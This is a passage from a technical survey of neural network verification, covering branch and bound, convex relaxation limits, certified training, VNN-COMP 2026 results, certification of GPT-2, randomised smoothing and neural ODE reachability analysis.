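Suppose the specification is that the output of $f$ never exceeds 1, and the verifier's upper bound with slope 0 is 2. The verifier can prove the specification with a single split on $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. If $x\le 0$, that neuron outputs 0 and $f(x)=x+1\le 1$. If $x\ge 0$, it outputs $x$, so $f(x)=1$.

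Splitting on a neuron deep in a network is less straightforward, because the inputs that turn it on rarely form a box. The verifier then has to use the split as an extra condition. For example, suppose that it wants to prove that the max network's output $N$ is at least $x_1$ when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Where $x_1\le x_2$, the output is $x_2$, so the verifier must show that $x_2-x_1\ge 0$. Over the whole square, the minimum of $x_2-x_1$ is −1, at a point outside this branch. An extension called β-CROWN adds a multiple $\beta\ge 0$ of the split condition. Since $x_1-x_2$ is never positive on the branch,

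$$N-x_1\;\ge\;(x_2-x_1)+\beta(x_1-x_2)=(1-\beta)(x_2-x_1),$$

and $\beta=1$ gives the required bound of 0. The verifier optimizes these multipliers along with the slopes. Ladner and colleagues report that the current version also adds cutting planes, which are further linear inequalities that exclude impossible combinations of values.

Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks because splitting on a neuron removes its relaxation error. Once the verifier has split on every unstable neuron, bounding the output on each part is a linear program. This argument requires a bounding method that is exact on linear functions, which interval arithmetic is not. On the half where $x\ge 0$, both neurons of $f$ are on, so $f$ is linear there, but interval arithmetic still gives $[0,2]$.

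Splitting can bring back exponential growth, because each split can double the number of subproblems. The verifier avoids this only if its bounds are tight enough to resolve most subproblems after a few splits, so tight bounds are worth the effort. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) gives an example where the verifier must split on every unstable neuron, even with the tightest relaxation that treats neurons one at a time.

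Splitting helps less for activation functions other than ReLU. A ReLU neuron becomes linear on each side of zero, but a piece of a tanh or sine curve is still curved, so further splits narrow the gap between the bounding lines without closing it. If the worst output exactly touches a threshold, the splitting may never end. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) chose better places to split in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*. Before verification begins, their program finds the split points that minimize the total area between the lines and stores them in a table. It also estimates which neuron's split would improve the bound most. Their method raised the share of problems verified from 4% to 60% on a network with four layers of 100 sine neurons.

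### The convex barrier

Some of the looseness comes from using one lower line per neuron when two are available. The lower bounds $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\ge 0$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\ge z$ both hold, and together with the upper line they form a triangle. This triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU graph between $l$ and $u$, where a convex set is one that contains the line segment between any two of its points. A verifier that uses triangles for all neurons has to solve a linear program. No method that relaxes each neuron separately, using only its input $z$, can give tighter bounds.

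*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) measured how much verifiers would gain by reaching this limit. Its experiments solved the linear programs exactly, including those for the bounds on every hidden neuron, and took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 nodes.

One of the networks that Salman and colleagues tested classified MNIST digits with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. It had been trained on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause mistakes. Its robust error is the share of test images that it misclassifies after some change of at most 0.1 per pixel. A mixed-integer solver with a one-hour limit showed that this error was between 16.25% and 34.37%. A fast relaxation method could prove only that it was at most 71.34%, and the exact triangle programs lowered this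 bound to 61.59%. Most of the gap between the fast method's upper bound and the solver's therefore came from relaxing neurons separately, and no better way of doing so could remove that part.

Salman and colleagues identify several causes of loose bounds. Each relaxation uses the range of one neuron and ignores how that neuron varies with others in its layer. Every unstable neuron adds some error, and loose bounds in early layers widen the ranges in later ones.

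The max network has the same problem. With inputs between 0 and 1, its output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+x_2$, and the triangle's upper line gives

$$N\le\tfrac12(x_1-x_2+1)+x_2=\tfrac12(x_1+x_2+1)\le 1.5,$$

although the true maximum is 1. One might hope to find another network that computes the same function and has exact triangle bounds. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, prove that there is none: for every finite ReLU network that computes the maximum of two numbers, the triangle bounds are inexact on some box.

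### Relaxing several neurons together

The looseness in the max network disappears if the verifier also uses $x_2$ in its bound on the unstable neuron. Since $x_1$ is at most 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)\le 1-x_2$, so the network's output is at most $(1-x_2)+x_2=1$. A triangle cannot express this inequality, because it relates the neuron's output only to the difference $x_1-x_2$.

Multi-neuron relaxations include such inequalities, which involve several neurons in a layer. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) exceeds the triangle limit in a related way, by treating the inputs of a single neuron jointly. In its experiments, a fast algorithm based on this idea outperformed the strongest possible method that uses triangles.

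Mao and colleagues prove that this approach also has limits. One of their examples has two inputs between −1 and 1, followed by two ReLU neurons with outputs $u_1$ and $u_2$. Either output can reach 2, but only when the other is 0. When both are positive, their sum is at most 1. The rest of the network computes $|u_1-1|+|u_2-1|$, whose true minimum over the reachable values is 1.

The points $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ are both reachable, so every convex set that encloses the reachable set also contains their midpoint, $(1,1)$. The network never reaches that point, where the formula gives 0. A layer-by-layer relaxation therefore cannot prove a lower bound above 0, however many neurons it considers together. Scaling up the final weights makes the error arbitrarily large.

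The problem remains when several layers are relaxed at once, if the relaxation covers only a fixed fraction of the layers, even 99%. Adding enough layers that just copy their input separates the two parts of the example, and the same argument applies. Mao and colleagues call this the universal convex barrier and also prove it for the sigmoid and tanh. Relaxing all the layers together can be exact, but finding the tightest such relaxation is no easier than the original verification problem.

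A complete verifier that relies on convex relaxation therefore needs something like branch and bound. Mao and colleagues show that, in the worst case, branch and bound never needs more subproblems with the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation than with a single-neuron relaxation, and for some networks it needs exponentially fewer. But each subproblem takes much longer to bound with the tighter relaxation, so the verifier could still be slower.

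### Networks built to have tight bounds

The width of the bounds depends on the network as well as on the function it computes. The running example has an equivalent form,

$$f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)\bigr),$$

which agrees with the original for every $x$. For $x$ in $[-1,1]$, the inner neuron has the interval $[0,2]$, so the outer one receives $[-1,1]$ and outputs $[0,1]$. The result is $[0,1]$, which is exact. In this form, the outer ReLU cuts off everything above 1, so the excess in the interval never reaches the output.

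Baader and colleagues (2019) used this kind of clipping to prove that for every continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and every tolerance $\delta>0$, some ReLU network has interval bounds within $\delta$ of the function's true minimum and maximum on every box in the region. Their proof cuts the function into horizontal slices of height $\delta/2$ and builds a small network for each slice. Clipping ensures that the interval for a slice is never wider than the slice. On any given box, at most two slices near the minimum and two near the maximum are uncertain, so the error at each end is at most $\delta$. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues extended the theorem to the sigmoid, tanh and most other common activation functions in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020).

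This seems to conflict with *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021), which proves that interval arithmetic can fail even for three data points on a line. The points are −2, 0 and 2, and a classifier should give a negative output at −2 and 2 and a positive output at 0. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier can give the correct sign at every distance less than 1 from each point, as the function $1-|x|$ does. But no ReLU network, of any size, allows interval arithmetic to prove this at all of those distances.

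Their proof uses the fact that such a network must output exactly 0 at −1 and at 1, where the sign changes. They show that if a ReLU network has the same output at two points, then the interval bounds for some interval strictly between those points include that output. So the bounds for some interval inside $(-1,1)$ include 0, and these bounds cannot prove that the output is positive there.

The two theorems are consistent because one allows a small error and the other does not. The obvious network for $1-|x|$ is $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. On $[-r,r]$ its interval lower bound is $1-2r$, so interval analysis proves the output positive only for $r<0.5$. Applied to $1-|x|$ with $\delta=0.005$, the universal theorem gives another network whose lower bound is at least $1-r-0.005$, which is positive for every $r$ up to 0.99. A smaller $\delta$ extends this to 0.999. But as $r$ approaches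 1, the true minimum approaches 0, so it eventually falls below the fixed error of any one network.

Mirman and colleagues also prove a limit that applies when there is a gap between the classes, but only for networks with one hidden layer. If nine or more points, spaced 2 apart, alternate between two classes, no such network allows intervals to prove the correct class within 0.5 of every point. Deeper networks can allow such a proof, by the universal theorem.

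In practice, the larger obstacle is finding a network with tight bounds. The constructions in both proofs grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and Wang and colleagues show that no efficient construction exists under standard assumptions in complexity theory. A fast way to convert any network into one with tight interval bounds would also be a fast way to estimate the original network's range, by propagating a box through the converted network. But for outputs between 0 and 1, estimating the range to within any tolerance below ½ is NP-hard.

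### Training a network for tight bounds

Networks trained in the ordinary way rarely have tight bounds. Mirman and colleagues note that for such networks, verifiers based on over-approximation can prove robustness for only a small percentage of the images on which attacks fail. Certified training addresses this by including the bounds in the training objective. For each training image, the program propagates a box of slightly altered images through the network and computes a lower bound on the correct class's score relative to the others. It then trains on these worst-case scores instead of the actual ones. Gradient descent can improve the bounds because they are functions of the weights.

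Salman and colleagues also trained the same two-layer MNIST architecture against a linear relaxation, again allowing changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The resulting network's robust error was 14.45%. The fast relaxation method proved an upper bound of 18.32%, and the triangle programs proved 17.24%, so relaxation error was now only a few percentage points. The mixed-integer solver also finished within its time limit, which it had not done for the networks trained in other ways. The convex barrier applies to networks in general, but training can produce networks for which relaxations are nearly exact.

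Certified training reduces accuracy on unaltered images. In the same experiments, the network misclassified 2.05% of these images after ordinary training, 4.09% after certified training for changes of up to 0.1, and 39.22% after certified training for changes of up to 0.3. The loss is greater on harder images. Baader and colleagues cite an interval-trained network from 2018 that correctly classified only 49.49% of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, while ordinary networks exceeded 95%.

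Intervals are the loosest of these methods, but they have generally worked better in training than tighter relaxations. Baader and colleagues (2023) credit the explanation to earlier work by Nikola Jovanović and others, which found that tighter bounds are harder to optimize. One reason is that they can change abruptly. If a program sets the slope to 0 or 1 according to a neuron's range, a tiny change in the weights can switch the slope, which in the running example would move the upper bound between 2 and 1. Interval bounds change continuously with the weights. However, their widths grow with the absolute size of the weights, so training against them restricts the network heavily, which is probably a large part of why accuracy falls. Mao and colleagues suggest training against multi-neuron relaxations instead. For any continuous piecewise linear function, these can give exact bounds on some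 network that computes it, but Mao and colleagues leave practical algorithms to future work.

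## What can be proved about trained networks today

The broadest public test of verifiers is the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020. It measures how many questions current tools can settle in a few minutes each.

### The 2026 competition

Each problem in the competition, called an instance, consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues ran thirteen tools on a regular track of 3,373 instances, grouped into 24 benchmarks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported eight teams and 16 regular benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Each team chose one of three rented machines of equal cost, two of which had a graphics processor (GPU). The time limits averaged about 140 seconds.

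A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, and nothing if it ran out of time. A wrong answer cost 150 points, so guessing paid only for a tool that would be right more than 93.75% of the time. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100, which made 2,400 the highest possible total. These are the results for the top four tools and for SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline:

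| Tool | Score | Instances settled | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the instances and SuperSimple 46%. SuperSimple searches for a counterexample by gradient descent, then computes bounds with CROWN and α-CROWN, and gives up if they are too loose. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Simple attacks therefore find most of the violations that any tool finds, and branch and bound is mainly useful for specifications that hold. Part of the gap may have a duller cause, since Ladner and colleagues list SuperSimple as taking part in only 17 benchmarks.

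Vibecheck settled 98% as many instances as the competition's winner. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant, mostly using the Opus 4.8 model. It combines zonotopes, linear bounds with adjustable slopes, mixed-integer programming and a branch-and-bound solver that its developers think may be new. The other methods were already in the literature, and Bak, who is also one of the competition's organisers, had built verifiers before. The result is better evidence that AI can quickly implement known verification methods under expert direction than that it can invent new ones. The competition recorded no wrong answers from Vibecheck, but this does not prove it sound, because a false "holds" is penalised only if another tool finds a counterexample.

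### What the instances ask

Many instances concern whether an image classifier's answer stays the same when the pixels change slightly. Others concern whether a network's estimate of the remaining life of an aircraft part stays in an expected range, whether a network's proposed settings for a power grid break physical limits by more than a tolerance, or whether a controller keeps a system stable.

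Almost a third of the instances (1,080) come from one benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters, and this inflates the totals somewhat. Even if all 209 instances that α,β-CROWN left open came from the other benchmarks, it would still have settled 91% of the instances there.

A bigger concern is that tool developers propose many of the competition's benchmarks, and a benchmark joins the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24. Proposers also fit their problems to what verifiers can handle. For a benchmark on vision transformers, they used unusually narrow models with two or three layers, which classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The specification lets each pixel value change by just 1/255 of its range. The proposers then discarded images for which an attack found a counterexample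 or simple linear bounds gave a proof. The remaining instances are hard for networks of this size, but 94% is not the chance that a verifier will settle a question about an arbitrary network.

Parameter counts can also be a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs, but it is used in only 18 instances, some of which let only a single pixel vary. Image generators with up to 68 million parameters have only five inputs that vary. In another benchmark, a robot's camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. With regions this small, even a large network probably has few unstable neurons. The ReluSplitter benchmark makes specifications harder to prove by rewriting networks as equivalent ones with more unstable neurons.

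Tools can compute bounds for very large networks, though the bounds may be too loose to prove much. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports bounds for a version of VGG-16 with 13.6 million neurons. Memory is another limit. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out that standard programs need all the weights and bound coefficients to fit on one GPU. They adapt two techniques from the training of large models to get around this.

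### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of a whole test set that a network classifies correctly and a verifier proves locally robust. It measures how robust a classifier is on ordinary inputs, which the competition does not, because proposers select the instances. Ladner and colleagues include figures from Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University for six networks that had undergone certified training. He ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. At a radius of 2/255, every colour value can change by up to 2 on a scale from 0 to 255.

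| Images and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

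At 8/255, a better verifier would raise the standard network's certified accuracy only slightly, to 36.83% even if all 134 images on which the verifier timed out were robust. So for at least 20% of the test images, the network classifies the original image correctly but misclassifies it after some permitted change.

At 2/255, the verifier's timeouts affect the comparison more. The wide network has lower certified accuracy than the standard network, but also more than twice as many timeouts. It could be correct and robust on anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61% of images, compared with 66.04% to 72.62% for the standard network, so these figures do not show which is more robust. In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 queries timed out, and these alone took about 830 hours. Kaulen calls complete verification a major bottleneck for progress on robust networks.

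### Transformers and language models

Attention makes bounds harder to compute. A transformer determines how much weight one position gives another by computing a vector for each and taking their inner product. Both vectors depend on the input, so the verifier has to bound products in which both factors vary, and interval arithmetic gives loose bounds on these. For $x$ in $[-1,1]$, $x\cdot x$ lies in $[0,1]$, but multiplying the interval $[-1,1]$ by itself gives $[-1,1]$. Huang, Wei and colleagues propose linear bounds with adjustable parameters for these inner products in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*.

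The transformer then converts the inner products into positive weights that sum to 1, and a verifier can use this constraint. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three weights in the ranges $[0.5,0.7]$, $[0.3,0.5]$ and $[0.2,0.4]$. The lower limits already sum to 1, so every weight must be at its lower limit, and the first exceeds the second by 0.2. Without the constraint, the ranges would allow the first two weights to be equal.

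Zhang and colleagues applied their method to GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token as a vector called an embedding. They tried to prove that the model's most likely next token stays the same when every number in every embedding changes by up to 0.002. The method proved this for 45 of 50 inputs when it compared only the 20 most likely tokens, and for 20 of 50 when it compared the whole vocabulary. In the first comparison, attacks changed the prediction on the other five inputs, so no sound method could have certified more.

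The method behind these certificates approximates the model by a linear function near each input, estimates the error of that approximation from samples and doubles the estimate for safety. The certificates are not strict proofs, because an estimate from samples can be too low, although Zhang and colleagues call their results sound and found no counterexample in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model. The certified region is also too small to contain any sentence except the original, since by their calibration, changes of 0.001 to 0.002 cover only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token.

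The results also get worse as networks get larger. For GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, Zhang and colleagues tested only whether the token that receives the most attention in the second layer stays the same. With changes of up to 0.0005, they certified this in 41.1% of cases, although attacks failed to change the token in 90.9%. Each input took about 45 minutes.

A useful guarantee about text would have to cover other sentences, and there are too many to list. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, which gives about $4\times10^{37}$ possible eight-token inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a sound black-box verifier must, in the worst case, query every input in the set being verified. It concludes that practical verification needs a structured input set, such as all sentences that fit a given pattern.

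Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, build an input set from synonyms. For each word, they take the smallest convex set that contains the embeddings of all its synonyms. Together, these sets cover every combination of synonyms without listing them. However, they report that verifiers do not yet scale to the full model, so they check GPT-2 one layer at a time, building each layer's input set from the internal states that altered sentences produce. These separate proofs do not combine into a proof about the whole model. Even a better verifier could not always prove that synonyms leave the model's prediction unchanged, because replacing a single word with a synonym changed the predicted next token in 21% of cases.

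In the competition's safeNLP benchmark, a language model called Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into a vector, but the verifier examines only the classifier that follows, which has 30 inputs and 128 hidden neurons. One task is to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. The benchmark's designers generated variations of each question and drew the smallest box around their vectors. The verifier tries to prove that the classifier is right everywhere in the box. Such a proof covers infinitely many vectors, but a variation the designers did not generate may fall outside the box.

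### Probabilistic certificates

If a network is too large for exhaustive proof, randomised smoothing can provide a guarantee for a modified version of it. Given any classifier $f$, define a new classifier $g$ that adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times and returns the class that $f$ chooses most often. Suppose that the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate, and that $f$ chooses class A with probability $p>\tfrac12$ on noisy versions of $x$. Then $g$ returns A for every input whose Euclidean distance from $x$ is less than

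$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$.

To see why, suppose $f$ returns A on one side of a flat boundary and another class on the other. Moving the input a distance $d$ straight towards the boundary lowers the probability of A to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-d/\sigma)$, which stays above ½ while $d<r$. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, implies that no other shape of boundary can make the probability fall faster.

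Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so a program estimates it by sampling. If $f$ returns A on 1,000 noisy copies in a row, $p$ is at least 0.9954 with 99% confidence. For $\sigma=0.25$, this gives a radius of about 0.65. If $f$ returned A on 10,000 copies in a row, the radius would increase only to 0.83.

The computing time depends only on how long $f$ takes to run, not on its structure, so the method works on very large networks. But the guarantee applies to $g$, which needs many runs of $f$ for each answer and is accurate only if $f$ is accurate on noisy inputs. A given Euclidean radius also allows a smaller change to every input at once when there are more inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so changing each by 2/255 moves the image a distance of 0.43, which is within the radius of 0.65, but changing each by 8/255 moves it 1.74. For the 150,528 inputs of VGG-16, even a change of 2/255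 to each is a distance of 3.04.

Conformal methods bound how a network behaves on random inputs. Suppose someone draws $n$ inputs from a distribution and records the margin by which the correct class wins on each. The margin of a new input from the same distribution is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all $n+1$ margins, so the chance that it is lower than all the others is at most $1/(n+1)$. With 999 samples, that is 0.1%. The bound of 0.46% after 1,000 passed tests is higher because it holds with 99% confidence, whereas the conformal figure is an average over all the samples one might have drawn. Neither bound covers inputs chosen by an attacker.

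Two of the competition's tools, NNV and its successor n2v, include conformal methods. According to Ladner and colleagues, these scale better to larger networks and inputs than NNV's other methods but provide only probabilistic guarantees. The competition's count of proofs can also include answers that are not proofs. SobolBox, which searches sampled outputs for violations, reported that 204 specifications hold. According to its own description, such answers are high-confidence but unsound.

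### Compact proofs from understanding a network

Strict proofs can cover every input if the specification concerns average performance. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried such proofs on small transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. They trained 151 of these models from different random starting points, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. The specification is that a model's accuracy over all $64^4=16{,}777{,}216$ inputs is at least some number $b$.

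Each proof consists of a program that computes $b$ from the weights and a theorem that, for any weights, $b$ never exceeds the true accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the number of operations the program performs. Running the model on every input is a valid proof and gives the exact accuracy, but it takes about $2^{47}$ operations.

Shorter proofs rely on mechanistic interpretability, working out the algorithm that a network's weights carry out. Gross and colleagues found that these models give more attention to larger numbers, multiplying it by about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and then copy the number that gets the most attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters, so a proof can assume the worst-case order and examine only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The proof takes about $2^{25}$ operations, roughly four million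 times fewer, and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.31% on average across the models.

Proofs that use even less computation give considerably weaker bounds. With about $2^{21}$ operations, the best proof establishes only 70.2%. Gross and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to small leftover terms in the weights that have no recognisable structure. For example, one component of the matrix that determines attention is about 600 times as large as the next, so the rest looks like noise. A proof that ignores the structure of this noise must assume that its parts combine in the most harmful way, even if they rarely do. Interval arithmetic gives loose bounds for a similar reason. The problem would probably be worse in deeper models, where these errors can build up over more layers.

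Researchers have since also tried to prove that a mechanism behaves as they think it does, but in pretrained models and only near particular inputs. Earlier researchers had identified two attention heads (attention computations that run in parallel) in GPT-2's first layer that find an earlier copy of a repeated word. Zhang and colleagues tested them on 60 sentences with a repeated name, allowing changes of up to 0.0005 in the embeddings. For one head, they proved that the token receiving the most attention stays the same in all 60 sentences, but for the other they could prove this for only one. These first-layer results do not depend on error estimates from sampling.

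Sparse autoencoders are networks that translate a language model's internal state into a few active features with readable labels. Ladner and Althoff computed bounds on the difference between the state and the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. Including verification in training reduced the bound for one layer of GPT-2 by about 90%. Even so, when synonyms replaced a sentence's words, only two or three of its 20 strongest features could be proved to remain.

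## Networks as differential equations, and the error of taking steps

The verifiers described so far treat a network as a finite list of operations. A residual network can also be described as a differential equation that its layers solve approximately. A proof can then concern either the exact solution or the steps that a computer takes, and the two can differ so much that only one is safe.

### From residual layers to a flow

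A residual layer computes $z+F(z)$, which is an Euler step of length 1 for the equation $z'=F(z)$. To reach time 1 in $N$ layers instead of one, divide each correction by $N$:

$$z_{k+1}=z_k+\tfrac1N F(z_k).$$

For $F(z)=z$, one layer doubles its input, two layers multiply it by 2.25, and ten multiply it by 2.594. As the number of layers $N$ grows, the factor approaches $e\approx2.718$, the flow's factor at time 1.

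A classical theorem bounds the error. Suppose that $F$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ and that the solution's second derivative, $F'(z)F(z)$, never exceeds $M$ in size. Then Euler steps of length $h$ are wrong by at most

$$\frac{hM}{2L}\bigl(e^{LT}-1\bigr)$$

at time $T$. Halving the step halves this bound, but extending the time makes it grow exponentially. *Universal Approximation Constraints of Narrow ResNets* (2026) uses a theorem of this type to show that residual networks and neural ODEs have the same dynamics in the limit of small steps. *Neural ODEs as the Deep Limit of ResNets with constant weights* (2019) had already estimated the error for networks that reuse the same weights in every layer, including the error in the derivatives that training needs.

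Most residual networks have different weights in each layer. They approach a differential equation only if the weights change gradually from one layer to the next, and training might make those changes abrupt. In *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs*, Marion, Wu and colleagues (2023) prove that a network that begins as a discretised neural ODE remains one under an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps.

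### Unique solutions and sensitivity

If $F$ is Lipschitz, exactly one trajectory passes through each state, so different trajectories never cross. On a line, they therefore keep their order. A one-dimensional flow cannot map every $x$ to $-x$, because the trajectories from $-1$ and $1$ would have to meet on the way. A residual layer with $F(z)=-2z$ can do this in one step, since it computes $z-2z=-z$, whereas the flow of $dz/dt=-2z$ over one unit of time only shrinks $z$ to $e^{-2}z\approx0.135z$.

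In two dimensions, a flow can map every point to its negative by rotating the plane by 180 degrees. Augmented neural ODEs use this idea by adding coordinates to the state, so that paths can cross in the original coordinates while staying apart in the larger space.

The same theory limits how much a small change to the input can matter. Two trajectories that start a distance $d$ apart are at most $e^{Lt}d$ apart at time $t$. This bound is often very loose, because $L$ measures how quickly $F$ changes but not whether it pushes states together or apart. For $z'=-2z$, it allows distances to grow by a factor of $e^{2}\approx7.4$ in one unit of time, when in fact they shrink by that factor. A more precise calculation follows the matrix $S(t)$, which records how each coordinate of the current state depends on each coordinate of the starting state. This matrix solves a differential equation of its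 own:

$$S'(t)=F'(z(t))\,S(t),\qquad S(0)=I.$$

Every Lipschitz neural ODE has some sensitivity bound, but a large bound does little to guarantee robustness. According to *Efficient Robustness Verification of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, researchers thought neural ODEs were unusually robust classifiers until strong attacks succeeded against them. *Approximation properties of neural ODEs* (2025) controlled the bound in an MNIST classifier by limiting the Lipschitz constant of a flow to $e^{\delta}$. Lowering $\delta$ made the classifier more robust but less accurate.

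### Enclosing every trajectory

To prove that a neural ODE stays safe, a verifier computes a tube, a set that contains every trajectory from the starting set at every moment up to some final time. It can build the tube one short interval at a time.

Take $z'=1-2z$ with $z(0)=0$, and consider the first quarter of a unit of time. Guess that the state stays in $B=[0,0.25]$. On $B$ the rate of change lies between 0.5 and 1, so in a quarter of a unit the state cannot fall and can rise by at most 0.25. It therefore cannot leave $B$, which confirms the guess. The second derivative, $-2(1-2z)$, lies between −2 and −1 on $B$, and Taylor's theorem gives

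$$z(0.25)\in 0+0.25+\tfrac12(0.25)^2\,[-2,-1]=[0.1875,\;0.21875].$$

The true value is about 0.197, while the Euler step alone would have given 0.25. The last term encloses the error of the Euler step, and the box $B$ covers every instant during the step. The verifier then starts the next step from the resulting interval.

### The wrapping effect

In more than one dimension, restarting each step from a box can make the bounds grow even when the true set does not. The equations $x'=-y$ and $y'=x$ rotate the plane about the origin at constant speed without changing any shape. Start with a square of side 1, centred on the origin and parallel to the axes. After a turn of 45 degrees, the square stands on one corner, and the smallest box around it that is parallel to the axes has side $\sqrt2$. If the verifier keeps only this box, the next 45-degree turn multiplies the side by $\sqrt2$ again. After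 eight turns, the true square is back where it started, but the verifier's box has side $(\sqrt2)^8=16$ and 256 times the square's area.

Researchers call this growth, which is a form of relaxation error, the wrapping effect. Shorter steps make it worse. A turn through an angle $\theta$ of up to 90 degrees multiplies the side by $\cos\theta+\sin\theta$, so 360 turns of one degree enlarge it about 480-fold, and the limit for ever smaller turns is $e^{2\pi}\approx535$. A verifier that shortens its steps to reduce discretisation error can therefore get a looser result.

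Zonotopes avoid the problem in this example because a rotated square is still a zonotope. They also avoid it for any linear differential equation. For a nonlinear equation, each step adds variables to represent the error. The verifier eventually has to merge some of them to keep the computation manageable, and merging brings back some of the wrapping.

Another remedy is to compute each enclosure from the original starting set instead of from the previous enclosure. *On the Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees* (Gruenbacher, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) proposes such a method, Stochastic Lagrangian Reachability. The starting states form a ball, and for each of a series of times, the method looks for the starting state whose trajectory ends farthest from that of the ball's centre. It needs to search only the ball's surface, because a flow maps the boundary of a set to the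 boundary of its image. It samples points on the surface, improves them by gradient descent, and uses interval arithmetic to find a region around each visited point that needs no further search.

The result is an ellipsoid that contains all the trajectories at that time with a chosen confidence, such as 99%. The number of samples in Gruenbacher and colleagues' convergence theorem can grow exponentially with the dimension. Their tube is a series of ellipsoids at separate times, so it does not by itself cover the times in between.

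### Tools for neural ODEs

Gruenbacher and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they knew of nobody who had successfully applied an existing reachability tool to neural ODEs. *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2022) presented NNVODE, which accepts models that mix neural ODEs with ordinary layers and computes enclosures meant to hold with certainty. It uses zonotopes for nonlinear equations and star sets for linear ones. Star sets describe a set by linear inequalities on shared variables.

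One of their tests was a neural ODE for a cartpole, a cart that balances a pole. NNVODE took 835 seconds to enclose two seconds of motion. JuliaReach, a general reachability tool, took 36 seconds, and GoTube, the successor to Stochastic Lagrangian Reachability, took 3,066. GoTube also produced the largest enclosures in most of the tests, so its use of sampling to avoid the wrapping effect gave no visible advantage. The comparison is rough because Manzanas Lopez and colleagues tried only three to five settings per tool and say they are not experts on all of them.

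Running time rose steeply with the number of coordinates. In a model of a damped oscillator, adding one coordinate to the state raised the time of NNVODE's fastest method from 34 to 146 seconds, and adding another raised it to 441 seconds. The tool's three other methods did not finish the case with both added coordinates in two hours.

Linear equations are much easier to verify. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues used NNVODE to prove that a car whose cruise control is a neural network keeps a safe distance. The computation took 0.86 seconds with a linear neural ODE as the model of the car and 999 seconds with a nonlinear one. They trained both models on simulated data, so the proofs apply to a real car only to the extent that the models match it.

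A more recent tool, TNODEV, uses enclosures that take much less computation and splits the starting set when they are too loose. Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2026) describe it as the first sound verifier for neural ODEs that combines a search for counterexamples, reachability and repeated splitting. Verifiers for ordinary networks have worked this way for years.

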